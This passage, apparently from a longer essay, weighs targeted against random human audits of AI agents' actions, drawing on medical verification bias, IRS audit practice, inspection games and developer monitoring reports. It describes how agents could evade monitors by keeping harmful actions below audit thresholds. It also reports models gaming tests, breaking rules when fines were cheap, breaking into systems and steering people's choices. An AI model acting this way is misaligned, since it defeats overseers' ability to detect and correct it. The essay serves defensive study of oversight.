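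Learning from the experts' answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a few early reviews wrongly make a certain score look safe, the system stops sending cases with that score to the expert, and nobody corrects the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming that the model is unreliable at each score until enough reviews have shown otherwise, which requires more reviews at the start. An AI developer could similarly audit some low-scoring actions before trusting that low scores mean safety.

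The number of reviews can also affect their quality. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts whose accuracy improves as they warm up and then declines as they tire. A system that accounted for each expert's workload was more accurate than earlier methods on all four image datasets. In a simulation by Turan, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and then got steadily worse. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Both studies assumed how fast people tire instead of measuring it, and Turan's was a small study by one independent researcher.

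If fatigue does matter, the developer in the example may be better off with fewer audits. Suppose that auditors who did 150 audits a week recognised 60% of harmful actions instead of 50%, and that the top 150 scores contained a harmful action 68% of the time. They would catch it 41% of the time (0.68 × 0.6), compared with 35% for 200 audits.

### When harmful actions score low

The main objection to targeted audits is that they fail when the monitor fails. If the scores had nothing to do with harm, targeted audits would be no better than random ones. If a compromised monitor kept every harmful action below the audit threshold, targeted audits would be worse than random ones, because they would never catch a harmful action. An agent could also push a harmful action below the threshold by filling the top of the list with harmless actions that look more suspicious.

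Targeted audits still seem better if we consider only one harmful action. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor is compromised, targeted audits catch the action 0.9 × 35% = 31.5% of the time. Random audits would be better only if the developer were more than 99.7% sure that the monitor was compromised.

But an agent may cause harm repeatedly. Suppose it takes one harmful action a week. With a working monitor, auditors will catch one after about three weeks on average, and the chance that they miss all of them for ten weeks is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With a compromised monitor, they never catch one. If the chance of compromise is 10% at the outset, the monitor is compromised in about 89% of the cases in which the agent is still undetected after ten weeks. The harm that remains after targeted audits is therefore mostly harm that the monitor can't recognise.

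A developer can reduce this risk by using several different kinds of suspicion score. In financial auditing, *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* (Tojiboyev, 2025) proposes using both exceptions and statistical outliers to find misstatements, then turning the confirmed cases into new rules. An AI developer could similarly rank actions twice, once by a language model's suspicion score and once by how unusual the network traffic was.

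Suppose the developer audits the top 100 actions on each of two lists, one ranked by the language model's suspicion scores and the other by unusual traffic. The first 100 include the harmful action 65% of the time, and the second 100 include it only 20% of the time. If the two lists miss actions independently, at least one includes the harmful action 1 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Auditors who recognize it in half of those cases catch it 36% of the time. If the language model is compromised, they still catch it 10% of the time through the traffic list. Averaging the two scores could give less protection, because a very low score from a compromised monitor might pull the average below the threshold. No combination of scores will help with an action that looks ordinary on all of them, which could easily happen if they all rely on the same log.

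Fixed rules can protect against some harms even if every score is wrong. For example, a developer could require an audit whenever an agent disables a security alert or deletes a backup. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for actions such as those that are high-impact, irreversible or novel, and would let automated policy handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also ties human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility.

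These rules use up part of the audit budget. If 150 actions a week match a rule, only 50 audits are left for the ranking. If 1,000 match, the developer has to choose among them, and may well use the suspicion scores again. The rules also miss dangers nobody thought to include and harm that an agent spreads over several steps that each look acceptable. Some rules depend on the monitors in less obvious ways, since software may have to decide, for example, whether an action is novel. The Singapore Consensus would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, but a compromised monitor could make a harmful agent look reliable.

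Developers can also audit sudden changes in scores. Suppose that commands that change access permissions averaged a score of 60 last month, but have averaged only 15 since the developer updated the monitor. Auditors could review some of the recent commands to see whether they are safer. The developer could also have the updated monitor rescore a fixed set of old actions. If their scores fall, the change must come from the monitor.

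However, scores can change for many innocent reasons, such as a new tool or a different kind of project, so some of these audits will find nothing. A single harmful action will hardly move an average, and a slow decline may not stand out in any particular week. A flaw the monitor has had from the start won't cause a change. If the monitor has always given a certain kind of harmful action a low score, and no other score or rule picks it out, auditors will never see it unless the developer selects some actions at random.

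## The case for auditing some actions at random

A random audit can reach an action that scored low on every list and matched no rule. Random audits are most useful for estimating how much harm a developer's monitor misses, and they may also deter an agent from causing harm. They seem a poor way to catch harm, because the chance of auditing any particular action is tiny.

### Catching harm

Suppose the developer chooses 40 of its 200 weekly audits at random and spends the other 160 on the actions with the highest scores. The top 160 will contain a single harmful action slightly less often than the top 200 did, say 66% of the time instead of 70%. Auditors recognise a harmful action in 50% of the cases where they review one, so targeted audits catch it 0.66 × 0.5 = 33% of the time, down from 35%. The random audits have a 40 in 100,000 chance of including it, which at the same recognition rate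 adds at most 0.02 percentage points. The overall chance of detection therefore falls by about two percentage points.

That is a bad trade unless the developer already distrusts its monitor. Let *c* be the probability that the monitor is compromised and keeps every harmful action out of the top 200. For a single act, the move pays only if

c × 0.02% > (1 − c) × 2%,

which requires *c* to be above about 99%. A developer who was that sure should replace the monitor.

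Random audits do much better against harm that happens often. Suppose 1% of all actions, or 1,000 a week, are harmful and the monitor flags none of them. Each random audit has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance of finding one, so the 400 random audits in ten weeks have a 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = 86.5% chance of finding at least one. The 1,600 targeted audits over the same period find none of them. The table shows how quickly the chance drops as the harm gets rarer.

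| Harmful actions a week, all with low scores | Chance of finding at least one in ten weeks | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 18% | 65% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |

Some kinds of misconduct are far more common than 1% in the right conditions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI models small coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to pass the faulty test in 103 of 120 runs, and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those 103. A monitor that treated passing tests as a good sign might give all of these runs low suspicion scores. An auditor who happened to read one of them could notice the problem by comparing the code with the specification.

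The first discovery also helps auditors catch similar actions. Once they know what to look for, they can search the log for more examples, write a rule that sends such cases to a person, and use the examples to improve the monitor.

If the monitor is working, auditing some actions at random delays detection only slightly. For an agent that takes one harmful action a week, the average wait until auditors catch it rises from 2.9 weeks to 3.0, or by about a day. This assumes that the harmful action seldom ranks between 161 and 200. If the top 160 contained it only 50% of the time, detection by targeted audits would drop from 35% to 25%, and the developer would have more reason to hesitate about auditing at random.

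### Estimating what the monitor misses

If auditors review only flagged actions, they can find only the harmful actions that the monitor flagged. The developer's records will then show no misses, however many harmful actions the monitor missed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when doctors use a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose screening test was positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

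*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50, and biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find cancer in five. Counting only the biopsied patients would suggest that the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

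But the doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. To correct for this, Begg and Greenes's method applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to all patients with the same scan result. The rate is two-thirds for the 100 patients with abnormal scans, which gives about 67 cancers, and an eighth for the 400 with normal scans, which gives 50. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

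The same approach works when different actions have different chances of an audit. In *inverse-probability weighting*, each harmful action that auditors find counts as 1 divided by the probability that they would audit it. If action *i* had an audit probability of pᵢ, then

estimated number of harmful actions = sum of 1/pᵢ over the audited actions that turned out to be harmful.

An action with a 1 in 100 chance of an audit counts as 100 actions if auditors review it and as zero if they don't, so on average it counts as one. This makes the estimate right on average, however flawed the monitor is. But this works only if every action has some chance of an audit. Under purely targeted audits, an action outside the top 200 has no chance of one, so no weighting can account for it in the estimate.

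Suppose that over ten weeks, the developer's 1,600 targeted audits find 40 harmful actions, and its 400 random audits find one more, which had a low score. Each of the other million or so actions had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a random audit, so that one discovery stands for about 2,500 harmful actions. The share of harmful actions that the monitor ranked highly enough for a targeted audit is therefore not 100%, as it seemed, but 40 out of 2,540, or 1.6%. (If auditors miss half of the harmful actions in both groups, the true numbers are twice as high but the share is the same.)

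The 1.6% figure isn't very reliable. With one discovery in 400 audits, the 95% confidence interval is about 60 to about 14,000 harmful actions. Even if the estimate of 2,500 were exactly right, another 400 random audits would have a 37% chance of finding none of them, in which case the monitor would look perfect again.

Cronin and Vickers found this problem in medical studies too. In their invented programme, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if doctors find five cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, 77% if they find two, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. One published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no woman with a negative test turned out to have the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single such case would have reduced the figure to 70%. In a heart disease study with 32 missed cases, changing that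 number to 25 or 40 would have moved the estimate by only about three percentage points. The precision of the estimate depends more on how many misses auditors find than on how many audits they do, so a developer with a good monitor may have to wait a long time for a precise estimate of how good it is.

More elaborate statistics can't make up for this shortage of misses. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, note that an earlier method based on inverse probabilities had little bias but larger standard errors than competing methods. A developer that runs several monitors can at least correct the accuracy estimates for all of them together, since *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of Begg and Greenes's method for three screening tests.

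The standard corrections also assume that only the test result affected who got a biopsy. Similarly, if auditors replace a dull action in the random sample with one that looks more interesting, the new action's recorded probability will be wrong, and so will its weight. Software should therefore draw the sample, and auditors should have to audit every action in it.

### What a clean record proves

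Random audits will often find no harmful actions, but that result still puts an upper limit on the share of all actions that are harmful. If that share is *p* and auditors recognise every harmful action they review, the probability that *n* random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so if *n* audits find none, the harmful share is no higher than 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

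After 2,000 clean random audits, the limit is 3/2,000 = 0.15%. But the auditors in the example recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, so their 2,000 audits are equivalent to 1,000 perfect ones, and the limit doubles to 0.3%. Up to 300 harmful actions a week would be consistent with the clean record. The 2,000 audits would take the developer ten weeks if it spent its whole audit budget on them, or nearly a year at 40 a week. If the harm were subtle and auditors recognised only 5% of it, the limit would be 3%.

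The rule of three gives too weak a bound to rule out rare harm. To show that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, the developer would need 600,000 clean audits, or almost 58 years of auditing at 200 a week. A year of clean random audits is good evidence that agents aren't routinely misbehaving in ways the auditors can recognise, but very weak evidence that no agent has carried out a single act of sabotage.

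### How the US tax authority does it

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both kinds of audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), several of whose authors worked at the IRS, describes the arrangement. The agency's National Research Program selects about 15,000 tax returns a year by *stratified random sampling*, which means it groups taxpayers by income and tax credits, then draws returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line.

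The IRS also runs operational audits to recover unpaid tax, and these usually concentrate on specific issues. For some of them, it scores returns with a statistical model called the Discriminant Function (DIF). Returns that are likely to need a large correction get high scores, which make an audit more likely.

The IRS trains DIF on the results of the random audits, not the operational ones. If DIF were trained only on returns it had selected, it could keep missing any kind of evasion it had missed at the start. The IRS also excludes operational audits when it estimates the part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, that comes from individuals' misreported income.

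An AI developer could copy this separation to measure its monitor, but it would struggle to train a monitor this way. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, 40 random audits a week would include about two harmful actions a year, and auditors would recognise one of them. The IRS has a much easier job because errors on tax returns are common. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, nearly half of randomly chosen returns needed a correction of at least $200.

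Random samples also have to be recent. *Tax Administration*, a 2003 report by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the IRS was still relying on data from a late-1980s study and was reviewing about 47,000 randomly selected returns for 2001 to update it. GAO's later report *Tax Enforcement* found that some risk scores in another IRS program, which covers returns claiming refundable credits, had not changed since 2001. AI developers release new models every few months, so a random sample of last year's agents may be a poor guide to this year's.

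People must also be able to check that the selection was random. In July 2022, a news outlet reported that the IRS may not have chosen taxpayers at random for its 2017 and 2019 research audits. The head of the IRS and members of Congress asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) to investigate, which led to TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). An AI developer could prepare for such questions by recording how it drew each sample in a log that neither its agents nor its monitors can alter.

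Critics say random tax audits burden honest taxpayers, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to cut the number of these audits further. Random audits of an AI agent do not put an innocent person through an investigation, so the main drawback is the time they take from experts.

### Doing both at once

Henderson and colleagues studied whether one system could both recover unpaid tax and estimate the tax gap. Using research audits from 2006 to 2014, where the correct result for every return was already known, they tested different methods of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. A machine-learning model predicted how much extra tax each audit would bring in. The researchers retrained it on the audit results after a one-year delay, because real results often arrive late.

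They compared four main approaches. A *greedy* method audits the returns with the highest predicted revenue, much like auditing the top 200 suspicion scores. *Epsilon-greedy* uses most of the budget the same way and the rest on returns picked at random. *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, their own method, sorts returns into bins by predicted revenue, chooses bins with a probability that rises with the prediction, and picks a return at random within each chosen bin. The last approach picks all returns at random.

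| Method | Extra tax found | Average error in the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy method found the most tax, though its lead over the two mixed methods was within the margin of error. But its estimate of underpaid tax was badly off. The researchers made this estimate by averaging the model's predictions over all returns, including unaudited ones, and the model had been trained mostly on returns it predicted would be profitable to audit. An AI developer that estimated the base rate of harm by averaging its monitor's suspicion scores would make a worse mistake, because any kind of harm the monitor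 couldn't detect would add nothing to the average.

Choosing 10% of the audits at random reduced the error by a factor of more than 2.5 and reduced revenue by about 5%. The revenue loss is close to the loss in the running example, where moving a fifth of the audits to random selection reduces targeted detection by about 6%, from 35% to 33%.

Adaptive Bin Sampling almost removed the average error. Because every return had a known chance of selection, the researchers could base their estimate on inverse-probability weighting instead of the model's predictions. However, the estimate varied more from one run to the next, with a standard deviation more than three times that of the greedy method. They could reduce this variation by giving every bin a minimum chance of selection, but that usually meant finding a little less tax.

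A developer could spread its random audits in a similar way. It could draw 20 from the 2,000 actions ranked just below the top 160 and 20 from the remaining 97,840, instead of drawing all 40 from the whole log. An action in the upper group would have a 1% chance of an audit, and one in the lower group about a 0.02% chance. This would help if the monitor tends to underrate harmful actions slightly. But if the monitor gives them the lowest scores, the split would halve the developer's chance of finding out. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged traffic is closer to drawing from the whole log.

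The tax results are encouraging about how little may be lost by auditing at random, but they don't show how precise an AI developer's estimates would be. Henderson and colleagues could audit about 6% of the returns a year, compared with 0.2% of actions in the running example, and tax errors are far more common than sabotage is likely to be. The greedy method also picked many ordinary returns by accident, because the amounts were hard to predict, and it learned from them. The developer can't count on such accidents if an agent is deliberately keeping its scores low.

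### Whether audits deter

Tax authorities also hope that the possibility of an audit makes people more honest. Game theorists study this effect through *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who could gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a version in which inspectors sometimes miss violations. Let *q* be the probability of an audit and *s* the auditor's sensitivity, so that a violator is caught with probability *qs*. A violator who escapes keeps a gain *g*. One who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. On average, breaking the rule is worth

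(1 − qs) × g − qs × P.

Obeying the rule is worth zero on this scale, so a violation doesn't pay if

qs > g / (g + P).

If all 200 weekly audits are random, *qs* is 0.1%, so the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain. With only 40 random audits a week, it has to be more than 4,999 times the gain.

An agent can't avoid a random audit by choosing a harmful action that it predicts will score low. It can avoid a targeted audit this way, because the probability of an audit is then zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. When the agent can't predict scores, targeted audits seem to be a much better deterrent. If they catch a harmful action 35% of the time, the penalty needs to be only about 1.9 times the gain.

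Random audits also deter a long series of violations better than a single one. If an agent planned 1,000 harmful actions, fully random audits would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If being caught once meant losing everything it had gained, a further penalty of about 0.6 times the total gain would be enough to deter it. Deterring an agent that planned one decisive act would still take a penalty 999 times its gain, which might be enormous. The developer's worst penalty is presumably to shut the agent down or retrain it, which may mean little to an agent that expects a newer model to replace it within months.

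In many inspection games, the inspector also reacts to the violator. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a game in which an inspection costs *k* and detecting a crime earns the inspector a reward *r*. In equilibrium, crimes occur at a rate of *k/r*, which doesn't depend on the penalty at all. If the penalty goes up, people commit fewer crimes, so the inspector finds fewer and stops looking so often, and crime returns to its old level. (The result is different if the inspector keeps the fines, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, but a developer doesn't profit from shutting down its own agent.)

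A developer could easily fall into this pattern. After a year of random audits that find nothing, a manager may well ask why five experts are still reading harmless commands. But if the agents were behaving well because of the audits, cutting the audits would remove their reason to behave well.

The usual answer is for the inspector to commit to an audit rate in advance and keep to it whatever the audits find. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a random strategy keeps the other side honest for as long as any inspections remain. Likewise, if an agent could learn on Thursday that the experts had used up their 200 audits, the audits would no longer deter it from misbehaving on Friday.

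### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

This argument assumes that the agent knows about the audits, cares about the penalty and considers both when deciding what to do. An agent that causes harm by mistake doesn't meet these conditions, because it doesn't realize an auditor would object. Researchers have only begun to test whether the threat of an audit deters agents that knowingly break rules.

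In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve AI models to act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. In some versions, the instructions also gave the fine for breaking the rule and described how likely a random audit was to catch a violation.

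When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. Adding a $2,400 fine and saying that an audit was unlikely to catch a violation made seven of the models less obedient. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and detection was likely. The expected cost of the small fine was less than the $2,400 saving, so breaking the rule was profitable on average, as in the inspection game. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

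The other five models obeyed the firm rule every time, even with the small fine. The comparisons between individual models are rough, because the researchers ran each combination only 25 times. Still, the experiment suggests that telling agents about a 0.2% audit rate could do more harm than good, because some models that would have obeyed a plain rule might conclude that breaking it is worth the risk. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to AI oversight, because the company, not the model, would have paid the fine.

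News of enforcement had a larger effect. When the regulation was worded more neutrally and carried the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed it 8% of the time. When the model also learned that another company had been fined, it obeyed 92% of the time. A developer might deter its agents more by telling them about violations that auditors had caught than by announcing the audit rate, at least with models like this one.

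Ozer and Nti tested a stronger threat in their coding experiment. In half of the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every file change after the task, but they didn't mention a penalty. In the five models of their registered experiment, the odds of cheating were about 40% lower with the warning, but the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

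The warning's effect varied widely between models. The two Claude models never cheated, with or without the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the warning and 75% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the warning and 26 of 60 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time in both conditions. These comparisons were exploratory and need replication. But if a promise to review everything barely changes how some models behave, a small chance of review is unlikely to change it more.

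In about a third of the runs where a model cheated, it considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice, so some models take detection into account. Much of the cheating may still have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted, since the instructions said the task counted as accepted only when all tests passed. In another 280 runs, Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in those runs, even though nobody had mentioned an auditor.

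## The case for relying less on human audits

In Ozer and Nti's last set of runs, a clearer instruction stopped the cheating that the promise of a full review had only reduced. The instruction also cost almost nothing, while experts' time is expensive. A developer with the money for five more auditors could ask whether it would catch more harm by spending that money on something else, most obviously automated checks that work differently from its existing monitors.

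### Agents' output grows faster than people can read it

People at the largest developers already read only a tiny share of what agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compile the figures for Anthropic in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform alone. People read about 50 of these, so an average transcript has at best a one-in-a-million chance of being read by a person. Reading only the flagged transcripts, at an hour each, would take about 2,500 full-time auditors.

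Hiring more auditors wouldn't solve the problem for long. When OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, they produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person working full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

Ordinary software work gives some idea of what happens when output outgrows the reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product) by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests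 rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The typical reviewer still did about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without commenting. People had also become the slow part of the process. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size.

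A sceptic about human audits can point out that there were no obvious failures, and that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change even fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only if they notice something wrong with it, so sabotage that went unnoticed would not affect the rate. The data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and did not cap its spending on AI tools.

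Agents can also do a lot of damage while people decide what to do. In the September case where a model in training found a way to the internet, a person began to review the alert within minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours later. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

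### Automated checks that work differently

People's main advantage was their independence, but software can also be independent. To beat a third similar monitor while recognising only 23% of harmful actions, a person would have to read every action. No person can do that, but an automated check could, and it would need to recognise only 0.1% of harmful actions to catch as many as 200 random audits a week.

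Three kinds of check seem promising, and each avoids different common causes.

| Check | Common causes it avoids | Common causes it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of a model's internal activity | Misleading written reasoning, gaps in a monitor's written instructions | Kinds of harm missing from the examples that trained both checks |
| Fixed rules on system logs | Flaws from model training, leniency, collusion | Dangers nobody thought of, activity nobody logged |
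| Models from other developers | Flaws peculiar to one company's training | Similar public training data, the same instructions, the same log |

Anthropic has some evidence for the first kind. It tested its safeguards on recordings of the three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In one incident, the model's written reasoning misled a monitor that read it, but classifiers based on probes flagged more than 40% of the steps in all three incidents. This comparison favors the probes because they are designed to flag almost any kind of hacking. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during its hacking tests because they would flag too much.

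Fixed rules differ most from an AI monitor. If a rule raises an alert whenever a machine contacts an outside address, no explanation of why the agent did it can change the result. However, the same employee may write both the rules and the monitor's instructions, and leave the same gap in both.

Models from other developers are probably the easiest to add but the least certain to help, since they read the same text in much the same way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers overlapped in their specific criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. A developer might also hesitate to show its most sensitive work to a competitor's model.

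Even mediocre checks could add up. Suppose a set of rules recognises 20% of harmful actions and a set of probes recognises 40%, both independently of the two monitors and of each other. The share of harmful actions that escape every check falls from 2.64% to

2.64% × 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.27%,

which is slightly better than adding the imaginary person who reads everything and recognises half. If the rules and probes find the same actions hard as the monitors do, the gain will be smaller. There is also a cost in human time. If each new check wrongly flags 1% of the 100,000 weekly actions, it adds about 1,000 flags for a team that can do 200 audits, so the developer will need yet more software to sort them. And however many checks it adds, it still won't know what all of them together miss, which was the best reason for auditing at random.

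### OpenAI's first five months

A sceptic can also point to the results OpenAI published in March 2026 from the monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed these.

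That is about 46 alerts a week, close to the 50 trajectories that people review at Anthropic. A small team could handle the human part of monitoring tens of millions of trajectories. The monitor also flagged cases that might have gone unnoticed, along with every case that employees had separately reported through internal channels, so their reports seem to have added nothing new.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship project at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, disputes that reading. If employees catch only obvious misbehaviour, a match between their reports and the monitor's flags shows only that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour too. Suppose agents take 100 obvious harmful actions and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor flags only the obvious ones. If employees report ten of the obvious ones, the monitor will have flagged all ten despite missing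 half of the harmful actions. The empty top severity level is ambiguous for a similar reason, since a monitor that failed to recognise scheming would also leave it empty.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use a more demanding test. They build *synthetic attacks*, transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitors flag them. But Anthropic publishes only how often its monitors flag the attacks, not how many of the flagged attacks then pass the later filters and reach a person.

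GovAI therefore recommends that companies report:

1. the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. the fraction of those attacks that the reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might carry out, because good results against unrealistic attacks would prove little.

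These figures would also help a developer decide whether to spend its money on people or software. Suppose it plants 100 synthetic attacks. The monitor flags 80, the filters discard 30 of those, and the reviewers escalate 25 of the 50 that reach them. A company that published only the monitor's result would report 80%, though its system as a whole caught 25%. If everything else stayed the same, a perfect monitor would raise the 25 to about 31, a filter that never discarded an attack would raise it to 40, and reviewers who never missed one would raise it to 50. In this example, spending on better human review could help the most, even though people handle the fewest transcripts, but the best choice would be different with better reviewers and a worse filter.

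Data on how well human reviewers perform is the hardest to find. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers downstream of the monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Some searches are far beyond what any team of people could do. The review that uncovered Anthropic's three hacking incidents missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR.

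The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

If a person could dismiss a transcript in one minute, reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 working years. Reviewing only the 9.2 million, at ten minutes each, would take almost 770. Random audits would also have been very unlikely to find the four incidents. These involved seven runs, so if each run produced one transcript, 10,000 random audits would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of the seven.

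The scan gives limited support to the idea that software can monitor AI without human audits. It worked on an already identified problem that leaves simple traces. An agent that quietly weakens a safety experiment may never contact an outside address. The model that reviewed the flagged transcripts also came from the same family as the models that produced them, so it may have shared their flaws.

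Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small number. A scan with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find, like the cases that OpenAI's employees reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run such a search, and even Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

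### What people would still have to do

A developer that accepted all of these arguments would still need people to decide what counts as harm. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they thought they were attacking a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had acted recklessly, which it now considers misalignment. People had to decide what was wrong in the transcripts that the scan could find. If Anthropic had written its first interpretation into a monitor's instructions, the monitor might have excused the same conduct.

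People also have to test the monitors, and this may be a better use of experts' time than auditing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the running example, one expert could do 120 audits in three weeks, covering 0.04% of the actions that agents take in that period. Fixing a weakness in a monitor improves the check on everything the monitor reads. But a random audit might reveal something that no tester had thought to look for.

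Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to do this work continuously, with access like an employee's and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters and whether people handle the flags properly. Some human review would remain, if only to give the evaluators something to compare the monitors with.

Finally, someone has to authorise the response. Software can stop an agent in seconds, and a mistaken stop does little harm if the agent is easy to restart. Releasing a model, approving a huge training run or weakening the oversight of agents is much harder to undo. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make such decisions at the leading companies, but expect that agents may soon take over some of them. They also doubt that a person's approval always reflects that person's own decision. In one trial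 they cite, AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time.

One suggested test is to plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones people reject. A manager who had seen no raw transcripts for a year might do badly on this test. If so, a developer that cut its audits to save money could also lose some of the judgement it needs for the decisions it meant to leave to people.

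## Do automated monitors fail together?

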